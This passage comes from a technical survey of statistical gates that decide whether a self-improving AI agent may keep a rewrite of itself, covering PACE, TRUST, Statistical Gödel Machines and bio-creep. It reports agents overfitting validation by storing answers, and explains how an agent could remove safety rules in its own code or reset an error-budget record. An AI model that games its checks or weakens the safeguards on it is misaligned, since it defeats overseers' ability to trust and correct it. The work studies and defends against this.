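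A longer test would reveal the loss, since p₀ scores 10 and p₅ scores 5 with a limit of 3T steps. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a short limit for routine checks and occasionally testing with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

### Gates that accept a small risk

Many gates classify a rewrite as safe or unsafe from a few measured features, without proving anything about it or running it on every case, so they sometimes make mistakes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can keep the total risk finite and still accept improvements forever. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe rewrite at step n, and tₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Both goals are met if the sum of the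 δₙ is finite and the sum of the tₙ is infinite.

Safe and unsafe rewrites can look alike to the gate. Suppose it judges each rewrite by a single number, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for safe rewrites and on 0 for unsafe ones. To accept fewer unsafe rewrites, the gate must raise its threshold, which also rejects more safe ones. If it accepts 1% of unsafe rewrites, it can accept about 9% of safe ones. If it accepts one unsafe rewrite in a million, it can accept only about nine safe ones in 100,000. Over a million steps, if the chances δₙ of accepting an unsafe rewrite may add up to at most 1, the chances tₙ of accepting a safe one can add up to about 87.

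Scrivens proves that if δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, and the two kinds of rewrite overlap in this way, the sum of the tₙ is finite. The agent then almost certainly stops accepting improvements eventually. Some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), can avoid this in theory, but the gains accumulate very slowly.

A sound gate avoids the trade-off because it never accepts an unsafe rewrite. Scrivens gives the example of a gate that accepts only small changes to settings already known to be safe. If the settings have a safety margin m, and a change of size s can use up at most L × s of that margin, the gate accepts changes smaller than m/L. When Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable numbers, the gate accepted about 35% of the safe changes, but its soundness depended on an unproven estimate of L. The method also rules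 out every large change the agent might propose.

### Learning from a finite sample

An agent's training data impose another limit, which more computing time would not remove. Suppose an agent sees a sample of cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and then picks a predictor from some family. A predictor is a rule that answers yes or no for every possible case, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong.

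In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a family of predictors is learnable if, for every ε and δ above 0, there is a sample size at which the agent has probability at least 1 − δ of picking a predictor whose true error is within ε of the lowest in the family. The cases must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, which the agent does not know. The guarantee is called distribution-free because the same sample size must work for every distribution.

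Whether this is possible depends on the family's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes to every number from k upwards" have VC dimension 1. For any single number, some of these rules answer yes and others answer no, but none answers yes to 3 and no to 5.

A family is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, then for any sample size m we can find 2m cases that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose we make these cases equally likely and choose each label by tossing a fair coin. Some predictor in the family gets every label right, but an agent with m samples sees at most half of the cases and can only guess the rest, so its expected error is at least 1/4.

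An agent that rewrites itself can change the family of predictors it chooses from when it learns. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) combine the predictors from every family the agent could reach through rewrites that its own decision rule would accept. They prove that distribution-free learning remains possible if and only if this combined family has a finite VC dimension. If the dimension is finite, a large enough sample makes the measured error close to the true error for every reachable predictor at once, whichever rewrites the agent chooses.

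Limiting the VC dimension of each family separately is not enough. A family with only one predictor has VC dimension 0, but infinitely many such families can together label any set of cases in any way. The first version of *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) mistakenly stated the condition for each family separately.

The theorem also applies when the agent changes its architecture, since an architecture determines a family of predictors. Changing only the learning algorithm cannot restore the guarantee if the family's capacity is infinite. But finite capacity is not enough if the agent moves to a weaker kind of computer. For example, rules of the form "yes to every number from k upwards" are easy to learn with ordinary memory, but an agent that rewrote itself to have only 100 possible memory states could settle on at most 100 values of k, however much data it saw.

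### Adding one degree at a time

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with polynomials. Suppose an agent answers yes to a number x when a polynomial of degree d is positive at x. Polynomials of degree d can label any d + 1 numbers in every way, but they cannot give alternating labels to d + 2 numbers because each polynomial changes sign at most d times. The VC dimension of this family is therefore d + 1.

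Let the cases be the numbers from 1 to 20, all equally likely. The right answer is yes above 10 and no otherwise, but each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. In the agent's sample, every number appears once, and the labels for 3, 7, 14 and 18 are wrong. The sign of a degree-1 polynomial can give the right answer for every number, but it then disagrees with the four wrong labels. Raising the degree by two allows two more sign changes, enough to match one more wrong label.

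| Degree | VC dimension | Disagreements with the 20 labels | Expected error on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 26% |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 29% |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 32% |

Each newly matched number makes up 5% of all cases, and the agent now disagrees with 80% of new labels for that number instead of 20%. The expected error therefore rises by three percentage points each time.

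Raising the polynomial's degree never worsens its fit to the sample, so an agent that judges rewrites by this fit, with even a tiny bonus for greater capacity, accepts every increase. If x can be any number and the agent never stops raising the degree, the combined family can label any finite set of numbers in any way. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite, although each polynomial family along the way has a finite one. Wang and colleagues prove that the same happens whenever such an agent can always find a rewrite that raises its capacity without worsening its fit. The bonus ensures this outcome, but an agent without one can also lose the learning guarantee if its decision rule permits unlimited growth in capacity.

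An agent that loses the guarantee can still learn. If it accepts a higher-degree polynomial only when the fit improves by enough, it can eventually learn any particular polynomial rule, though it can't know in advance how many examples it will need. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts. The position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on their work to argue that self-modification can erode an agent's ability to learn until nobody can correct it. This could happen, but the theorem alone does not establish it, because an agent without a worst-case guarantee may still be easy to teach.

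### A validation margin and a capacity cap

Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two parts. Before looking at the test data, the designers fix a large family of predictors with VC dimension at most K. They also set aside a validation sample, which is independent of the data from which the agent learns. The agent's first family must lie inside the large one, and the gate then accepts a rewrite only if it meets both of these conditions:

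- **Validation margin.** The new predictor's error on the validation sample is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity cap.** The new family lies entirely inside the large family.

Here ε is large enough that, with high probability, the validation error of every predictor in the large family is within ε of its true error. The number τ is the smallest real improvement the designers want to accept.

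Suppose ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, so the validation error has to fall by 0.05, for example from 0.20 to 0.15. The old predictor's true error is then at least 0.18 and the new one's is at most 0.17, so the true error has fallen by at least 0.01. The same reasoning applies to every rewrite the gate accepts. In the polynomial example, the move from degree 1 to degree 3 would almost certainly fail a large validation test, because it makes predictions on new cases worse.

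Without the cap, validation would not be enough, because an agent that can propose unlimited predictors will eventually find one that passes by luck. With only 20 validation cases, a predictor that guesses at random matches all the labels about once in a million tries. With the cap, the designers can choose an ε that covers every predictor the agent might propose. The agent can then reuse the same validation sample, and the gate's guarantee does not weaken with each rewrite. This differs from tests that have to divide their tolerance for error among many rounds. The designers must still choose the large family, ε and τ without looking at the validation sample.

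The guarantee requires a large validation sample. Up to a constant factor, the required number of cases is (K + ln(1/δ))/ε², where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. For K = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, this is about 32,000 cases. A common estimate of the capacity K of a neural network with W adjustable numbers is W ln W, also up to a constant factor. A network with a million such numbers would then need about 35 billion cases. The bounds are too pessimistic for many real networks, but replacing them with rules of thumb would remove the guarantee.

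The gate also stops the agent from improving indefinitely. If its first predictor has a true error of 0.20 and the best in the large family has 0.10, the gate can accept at most ten rewrites that each reduce the error by 0.01. Designers can raise the cap as they collect more data, but then each larger family needs its own guarantee. The gate doesn't ensure that the agent finds the best predictor within the cap, either. With enough training data, the agent's last predictor will be close to the best in the last family it adopted, but even the best predictor in that family may be poor.

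In an experiment in the 2025 version, an agent with both parts of the gate made a few early changes and then stopped, with an average loss of 0.350 on test data. An agent whose capacity could grow without limit kept changing and ended with a loss of 0.409. These results agree with the theory, though one experiment cannot show how often real systems would behave this way.

The assumptions about data are harder to satisfy for an agent that acts in the world. A rewritten agent may visit different websites, attract different users or collect different examples, and its new cases then no longer come from the distribution the validation sample represents. If the agent with the polynomial starts to receive numbers above 20, the earlier validation error gives no guarantee about its answers to them. Wang and colleagues say that changing or interactive data would require other mathematical tools. An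 agent that changes several parts of itself at once also needs a cap on the combined capacity, because changes that are harmless individually can together allow unlimited capacity. Finding a computable estimate of capacity that stays valid for such combinations is an open problem.

The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues require that the gate be fixed or that every permitted change to it preserve the cap. Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent able to rewrite all of its own code can remove any safety rule written there. A second rule forbidding the removal would be in the same code, so the agent could rewrite that too. They conclude that an unconditional limit must be enforced from outside the program, by hardware, a separate system or an institution that the agent cannot alter.

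## What can statistical tests guarantee about a series of rewrites?

A validation margin that covers every predictor an agent might adopt can require tens of thousands of test cases, but many self-improving agents have a few hundred at most. These agents usually leave the language model unchanged and rewrite its harness, which is the prompts, memory, tools and code around it. After each rewrite, the agent answers a small set of validation questions and keeps the new version if it scores higher than the old one. Researchers call this rule greedy acceptance.

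### Why a higher score is not enough

Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 40 questions, and on ten of them exactly one version is right. If the rewrite makes no difference to accuracy, each of those ten is like a coin toss, and the new version comes out ahead 38% of the time. An agent that accepts every rewrite that comes out ahead would accept about eleven out of thirty such rewrites. Even a rewrite that loses six of the ten questions on average, and so lowers accuracy by five percentage points, comes out ahead about one time in six.

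Adding questions reduces noise slowly, since halving it takes four times as many, and the agent can always make more attempts. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares such an agent to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whichever look significant. In one of its experiments, small language models solved school arithmetic problems while another model proposed changes to their prompts. The solvers' answers were partly random, and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance with 40 validation questions kept an average of 13 to 21 changes per run, depending on the model. On 120 fresh questions, 72% to 100% of those changes brought no improvement, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by about five points.

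*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) traces one mistake of this kind in an agent that writes programs. The rewrite had the agent finish once its program passed the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate accepted the rewrite. But on 300 fresh problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. In one of these problems, Martians work five days and then rest for two, and the program must find the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a year of n days. The first example is a year of exactly two weeks. The rewritten agent's program got that right but ignored any days left over after whole weeks when it calculated the maximum, so it failed the second example, a year of two days.

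Reusing validation questions causes a further problem if the agent also learns from them. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues used the same 20 questions both to propose changes and to test them. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The average validation score rose by as much as 24.4 points. The average score on fresh questions peaked after one round, 5.1 points above where it started, and by round 10 it was 2.2 points below where it started. One rewrite stored a validation question about a Lady Gaga album together with its answer. The agent then got that question right, but it also retrieved the memory for other questions containing the word "album", which changed the paragraphs it selected as evidence. Scores fell on 13 of 100 fresh questions and rose on none.

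### Evidence as winnings

PACE, the gate that ZayxShawn proposes, uses a betting game instead of comparing scores. It runs the old and new versions on the same questions and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. A bettor starts with $1 and bets half of the money on the new version before each remaining question. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the rewrite as soon as the bettor reaches $20.

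If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, so the bettor's average wealth never exceeds $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above $1. The bettor's wealth is an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The hypothesis here is that the rewrite is no improvement, and an e-value of 20 is strong evidence against it. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach $20, but with one loss along the way the bettor needs ten wins. The gate can check the total after every question without weakening the guarantee, which is not true of an ordinary significance test with a fixed sample size.

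ZayxShawn tested PACE on agents whose prompts contained one deliberately harmful instruction, so that a known improvement was available. PACE accepted only the removal of that instruction. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, 30% to 42% of which were not improvements. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. It can miss small gains, which may not produce enough wins before the questions run out. When a milder instruction left only 18 points to gain, PACE gained 14 on average.

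The 5% limit applies to each rewrite separately. If an agent tried thirty useless rewrites and each independently had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of accepting at least one would be 79%. ZayxShawn tried a correction across rounds but dropped it because it sometimes rejected the real improvement. The limit also holds only if the bets are fair when a rewrite is useless, and reusing questions can make them unfair. A rewrite that stores the answer to a validation question is almost certain to win the bet on that question, even if it is no better on anything else.

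### A limit on any mistake in the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance that the agent ever accepts a rewrite that is not an improvement. It replaces the proof that the original Gödel machine required with a statistical test on fresh evidence. The test for attempt k has at most an αₖ chance of accepting a rewrite that is no better than the present agent, and the levels αₖ must add up to at most δ. The chance of at least one mistake is no greater than this sum, so it is at most δ however many rewrites the agent tries. The agent's true score therefore never falls, with probability at least 1 − δ.

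One suitable choice is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)), because these levels add up to δ over an endless series of attempts. If δ is 0.05, the first attempt has level 0.025 and needs an e-value of 40, while the tenth has level 0.00045 and needs an e-value of 2,200.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a program that calculates integrals with Simpson's rule, a standard method of approximation. Each rewrite changed the number of intervals, and the true score was the fraction of 36 integrals that the program calculated accurately enough. They ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds each. One gate accepted any rewrite that came out ahead in eight random comparisons, and it made at least one harmful mistake in 76.5% of the series. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none. Its average final score was 77.66%, compared with 75.82% for the other gate, but it needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons.

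This is good evidence for careful testing, but not for a limit on the whole run. A gate that tested each rewrite at the 5% level, with no overall budget, also made no mistakes, finished at 77.68% and used fewer comparisons. In simulations with random gains and losses, the overall budget reduced the share of series with a mistake from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. However, nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of rewrites that had no effect, and the agents ended with lower scores because they also rejected more real improvements.

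A late rewrite may have little chance of passing. In these simulations, a rewrite with a gain of 0.10 passed the test 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level used for the tenth attempt. No test limited to the same 512 observations could have passed it more than 14.6% of the time at the tenth attempt's level. Wu and colleagues also prove that if every attempt can use only a fixed number of such yes-or-no observations, the agent almost surely stops accepting rewrites eventually, as in Scrivens's result. Their bound on the number of acceptances is far too large to predict when a real agent would stop.

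Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The first rewrite, further training at a lower learning rate, was right where the old version was wrong on 3,941 of 25,000 random draws, and wrong where it was right on 954, so the gate accepted it. A second rewrite, trained from the improved classifier, was right where that classifier was wrong on 401 draws and wrong where it was right on 405, so the gate rejected it. The procedure can therefore run from start to finish, but two attempts are too few to measure its error rate. In the current version of the paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count several earlier learning results as certified improvements, because the reported bounds do not support that claim.

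### A limit on the share of bad rewrites

Gao and colleagues accept that a long run will contain some mistakes and limit how large a share of the accepted rewrites they make up. Their gate is called TRUST (Trustworthy Recursive Updates with Statistical Testing). Let Δ be the new version's true score minus the old version's, with scores between 0 and 1. In each round TRUST tests the hypothesis

Δ ≤ −ε,

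where ε is the loss that the designers will tolerate. If the evidence against this hypothesis is strong enough, TRUST accepts the rewrite. With ε = 0.10, the gate has to rule out a loss of ten points or more, but it does not have to show that the rewrite is an improvement. Drug trials use the same kind of test, called a noninferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one.

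TRUST controls the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted rewrites that are unacceptable, meaning worse by ε or more. A run that accepts ten rewrites, two of them unacceptable, has a share of 0.2, and a run that accepts none counts as 0. TRUST keeps the average share over possible runs at or below a budget q. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the probability of accepting even one unacceptable rewrite. With q = 0.1, every rewrite accepted in one run out of ten could be unacceptable, as long as the other nine runs accepted no unacceptable ones.

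The evidence is again a bettor's money M, which starts at 1. For each question, TRUST subtracts the old version's score from the new version's and converts the difference into a number y, which is 1 for a complete win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a complete loss. It then multiplies M by

1 + η · (y − u)/u,

where η is the fraction of the money at stake and u = (1 − ε)/2. If the rewrite really is worse by ε or more, y averages at most u on fresh questions, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. With half the money at stake, the multipliers are as follows.

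| Result for the new version | Multiplier if ε = 0.10 | Multiplier if ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| win | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| tie | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When some loss is tolerable, ties count as weak evidence that a rewrite is acceptable, because a much worse version would tie less often. A rewrite with 10 wins, 2 losses and 28 ties ends with evidence of about 134 if the tolerated loss ε is 0.10, but about 14 if ε is 0.

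TRUST accepts a rewrite when M reaches 1/α, where α is the level of that round's test. It sets α by multiplying the remaining budget, the fraction of it to use this round, and one more than the number of rewrites accepted so far. It then divides α by that last number and deducts the result from the budget. By default, the fraction is one over the number of rounds left. The example below shows the early rounds for a total budget of 0.1 and ten rounds, ignoring TRUST's caps on α and the fraction.

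| Round | Budget left | Accepted so far | Level α | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1 × 1/10 × 1 = 0.01 | 100 |
| 2, after a rejection | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 × 1/9 × 1 = 0.01 | 100 |
| 2, after an acceptance | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 × 1/9 × 2 = 0.02 | 50 |
| 3, after two acceptances | 0.08 | 2 | 0.08 × 1/8 × 3 = 0.03 | 33 |

TRUST deducts 0.01 for each round in every row, although the test becomes easier to pass after each acceptance, because one mistake is a smaller share of the accepted rewrites when there are more of them. If the gate has already accepted R rewrites, a mistake now can add at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of mistakes. The chance of that mistake is at most α, so the round adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected share, which is the amount TRUST deducts. The deductions never exceed q in total, so neither does the false evolution rate. The argument does not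 require the rounds to be independent.

TRUST can also spend its budget unevenly. Before each test, a language model reads the proposed rewrite and the results of earlier rounds, then recommends spending more or less of the budget on that test. Poor advice can waste the budget on bad proposals but cannot break the guarantee, because the deductions still follow the same rule.

### Correcting for reused questions

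TRUST draws each round's questions from a fixed pool and then returns them, so later rounds often repeat earlier questions. To allow for this, it raises u slightly, to

u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ,

where ζ is the chance that the next question has appeared before and β is an allowance for how much reuse can flatter a bad rewrite. Suppose the pool has 200 questions, the first round used 40 of them, ε is 0.10 and β is 0.01. At the first draw of the second round ζ is 0.2, so u rises from 0.45 to 0.452. Once every question has appeared, u is 0.46. Since y changes by half as much as the difference in scores, β = 0.01 allows reuse to flatter a rewrite by two percentage points.

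The guarantee depends on this allowance being large enough. Gao and colleagues assume that it is, and have no method for estimating β from data. Their own agents could plausibly exceed it. A single rewrite could store up to three solved cases in the agent's memory. In the second round, storing the answers to three of the 40 questions used so far could raise the score on those questions by up to 7.5 points without helping on any others.

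A larger β would be safer but would lose some improvements. On HotpotQA, with one of the two language models tested, 23% of accepted rewrites failed to improve the score on fresh questions when no correction was used. With β = 0.01, that share fell to 10%, and the final gain rose slightly, from 11.0 to 11.6 points. With β = 0.03, the share was zero, but the gain fell to 7.1 points, and with β = 0.05 the gain was 2.8 points.

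### How the gates compare

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with the other gates on HotpotQA, on DROP, which tests numerical reasoning about passages of text, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. They used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, which gave six settings. The models stayed fixed while the agent revised its reasoning instructions, its selection of context, its memory and its workflow. The researchers planted weaknesses in every agent at the start so that there was something to repair. Each gate ran five times per setting. A run lasted 30 rounds, and each round used up to 40 validation questions from a pool of 200. The researchers measured the results on 300 other questions. For TRUST they set q = 0.30, ε = 0.10 and β = 0.01.

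The table shows averages over the six settings. A rewrite is inferior here if it did not raise the score on the 300 questions, so ties count as inferior.

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Inferior share of accepted rewrites | Share of improving rewrites accepted | Largest fall during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.11% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
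| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

TRUST had the highest average gain and almost eliminated the losses that greedy acceptance caused. But greedy acceptance finished only 1.2 points behind on average, and ahead in two of the six settings, because it also accepted far more of the real improvements. TRUST gained more than PACE in all six settings, though by only 0.3 points in one of them. PACE accepted a smaller share of inferior rewrites, 1.11% against TRUST's 2.78%, but the reported averages and standard errors imply that these figures come from only one PACE run and two of TRUST's thirty runs.

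The comparison puts Statistical Gödel Machines at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues attribute the machines' poor results to the limit on the chance of any mistake in the whole run, but the choice of test also matters. With 40 questions and the generous total error budget of 0.5 that they allowed, a first rewrite passes the Hoeffding test only if it leads by more than 32 points. By the tenth attempt, the lead must exceed 47 points. Wu and colleagues also permit betting tests like PACE's, which can need much less evidence, but the comparison did not include a betting test with a limit on the whole run.

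The tolerance ε had a large effect. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, TRUST accepted nothing when ε was 0. When ε was 0.15, 58% of the rewrites it accepted were inferior and the largest fall averaged 5.3 points, about as bad as greedy acceptance. This does not contradict the guarantee with q = 0.30, which applies only to losses of 15 points or more.

### Tolerated losses add up

Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the agent accepts thirty rewrites that each lower its true score by slightly less than 0.01. None counts as unacceptable, so the false evolution rate is zero, but the agent's true score has fallen by nearly 0.30. With the tolerance of 0.10 used in the experiments, three rewrites could cause the same drop.

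Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. A series of drugs, each slightly worse than the last but within the permitted margin, can end with one that hardly works. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same effect in diagnostic software that its makers keep updating. In their simulations, it occurred often under simple approval rules, whether the rule compared each update with the current version or with the first approved one. Comparing with the first version stops permitted losses from accumulating below that version's performance, but the software can still lose all its later gains. They reduced the problem with policies that limit errors over the whole series and also compare updates with earlier approved versions. TRUST, by contrast, compares each rewrite only with the current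 agent.

Gao and colleagues do prove a lower bound on the final gain that takes tolerated losses into account. Let P be the expected total of all the improvements that the agent proposes, and n the number of validation questions per round. For large enough samples, the expected gain is at least

(1 − e^(−κn)) · P − (tolerated losses accepted) − (the sum over rounds of α × any loss beyond ε),

where κ is a positive constant and the losses are expected values. The first term says that the gate eventually misses almost no improvements. The last is small because α is small. Nothing in the bound keeps the middle term small, though. If thirty rounds each bring an accepted loss of 0.0099 and ten others each offer an improvement of 0.025, P is 0.25 and the tolerated losses are 0.297. The bound is then negative, so it is consistent with an agent that ends up worse than it began.

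The first term is also far from its limit at realistic sample sizes. TRUST mixed four bet sizes in the experiments, and only the smallest, a tenth of the money, meets the theorem's conditions. With that bet, the formula in the proof makes κ about 0.00006, so e^(−κn) falls to 1% only when n exceeds 70,000 questions, drawn from a much larger pool. This is the worst case, and large improvements need far fewer questions. But in the experiments, with at most 40 questions a round, TRUST accepted only 14% of the improving rewrites. The small falls during each run of the experiments are better evidence than the bound is that losses did not accumulate over thirty rounds.

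A gate can instead require a positive gain from each rewrite. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that separately measures how much a rewrite gains on tasks where the agent has been failing and how much it changes scores on tasks where the agent has been succeeding. The gate accepts the rewrite only if the gain exceeds the largest loss that this change could represent, after allowing for measurement error. Suppose an agent fails 40% of the time, a rewrite adds at least 0.05 to its overall score through the failed tasks, and scores on the other tasks change by at most 0.03 on average. The overall gain is then at least 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.032. With high probability, these guaranteed gains add up over the whole run, so small losses cannot accumulate unnoticed. However, the rule limits how far the agent can improve. When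 the agent already scores close to 1, the possible gain is too small to exceed the largest possible loss, so the gate rejects even harmless improvements. The paper raises this limit with a second rule that measures each rewrite's actual losses on tasks the agent used to get right, but confirming smaller gains then takes more evaluation.

### Changing tasks and a fixed gate

These guarantees apply to a particular set or distribution of tasks. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods against bio-creep control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Cai and colleagues deduct an allowance for drift from the guaranteed gain, but designers need a limit on the drift to calculate the allowance. TRUST assumes a fixed distribution of tasks.

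To keep the agent from weakening the gate, Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the confirmation data, the test and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no rewrite can change. With a total budget of 0.05 divided as above, an agent that could reset the record after every failed attempt would have a 2.5% chance of a mistake on each new attempt. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also places its safeguards where the agent cannot edit them, and recommends that people review the rewritten code before using it.

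In TRUST, the procedure that proposes rewrites is also fixed. It learns from the results of earlier rounds, but the agent does not rewrite it. The experiments therefore tested agents that improve how they solve problems but not how they improve themselves. Rewriting the proposer would mainly affect the quality of later proposals, which a test of how well the agent answers current questions would not measure.
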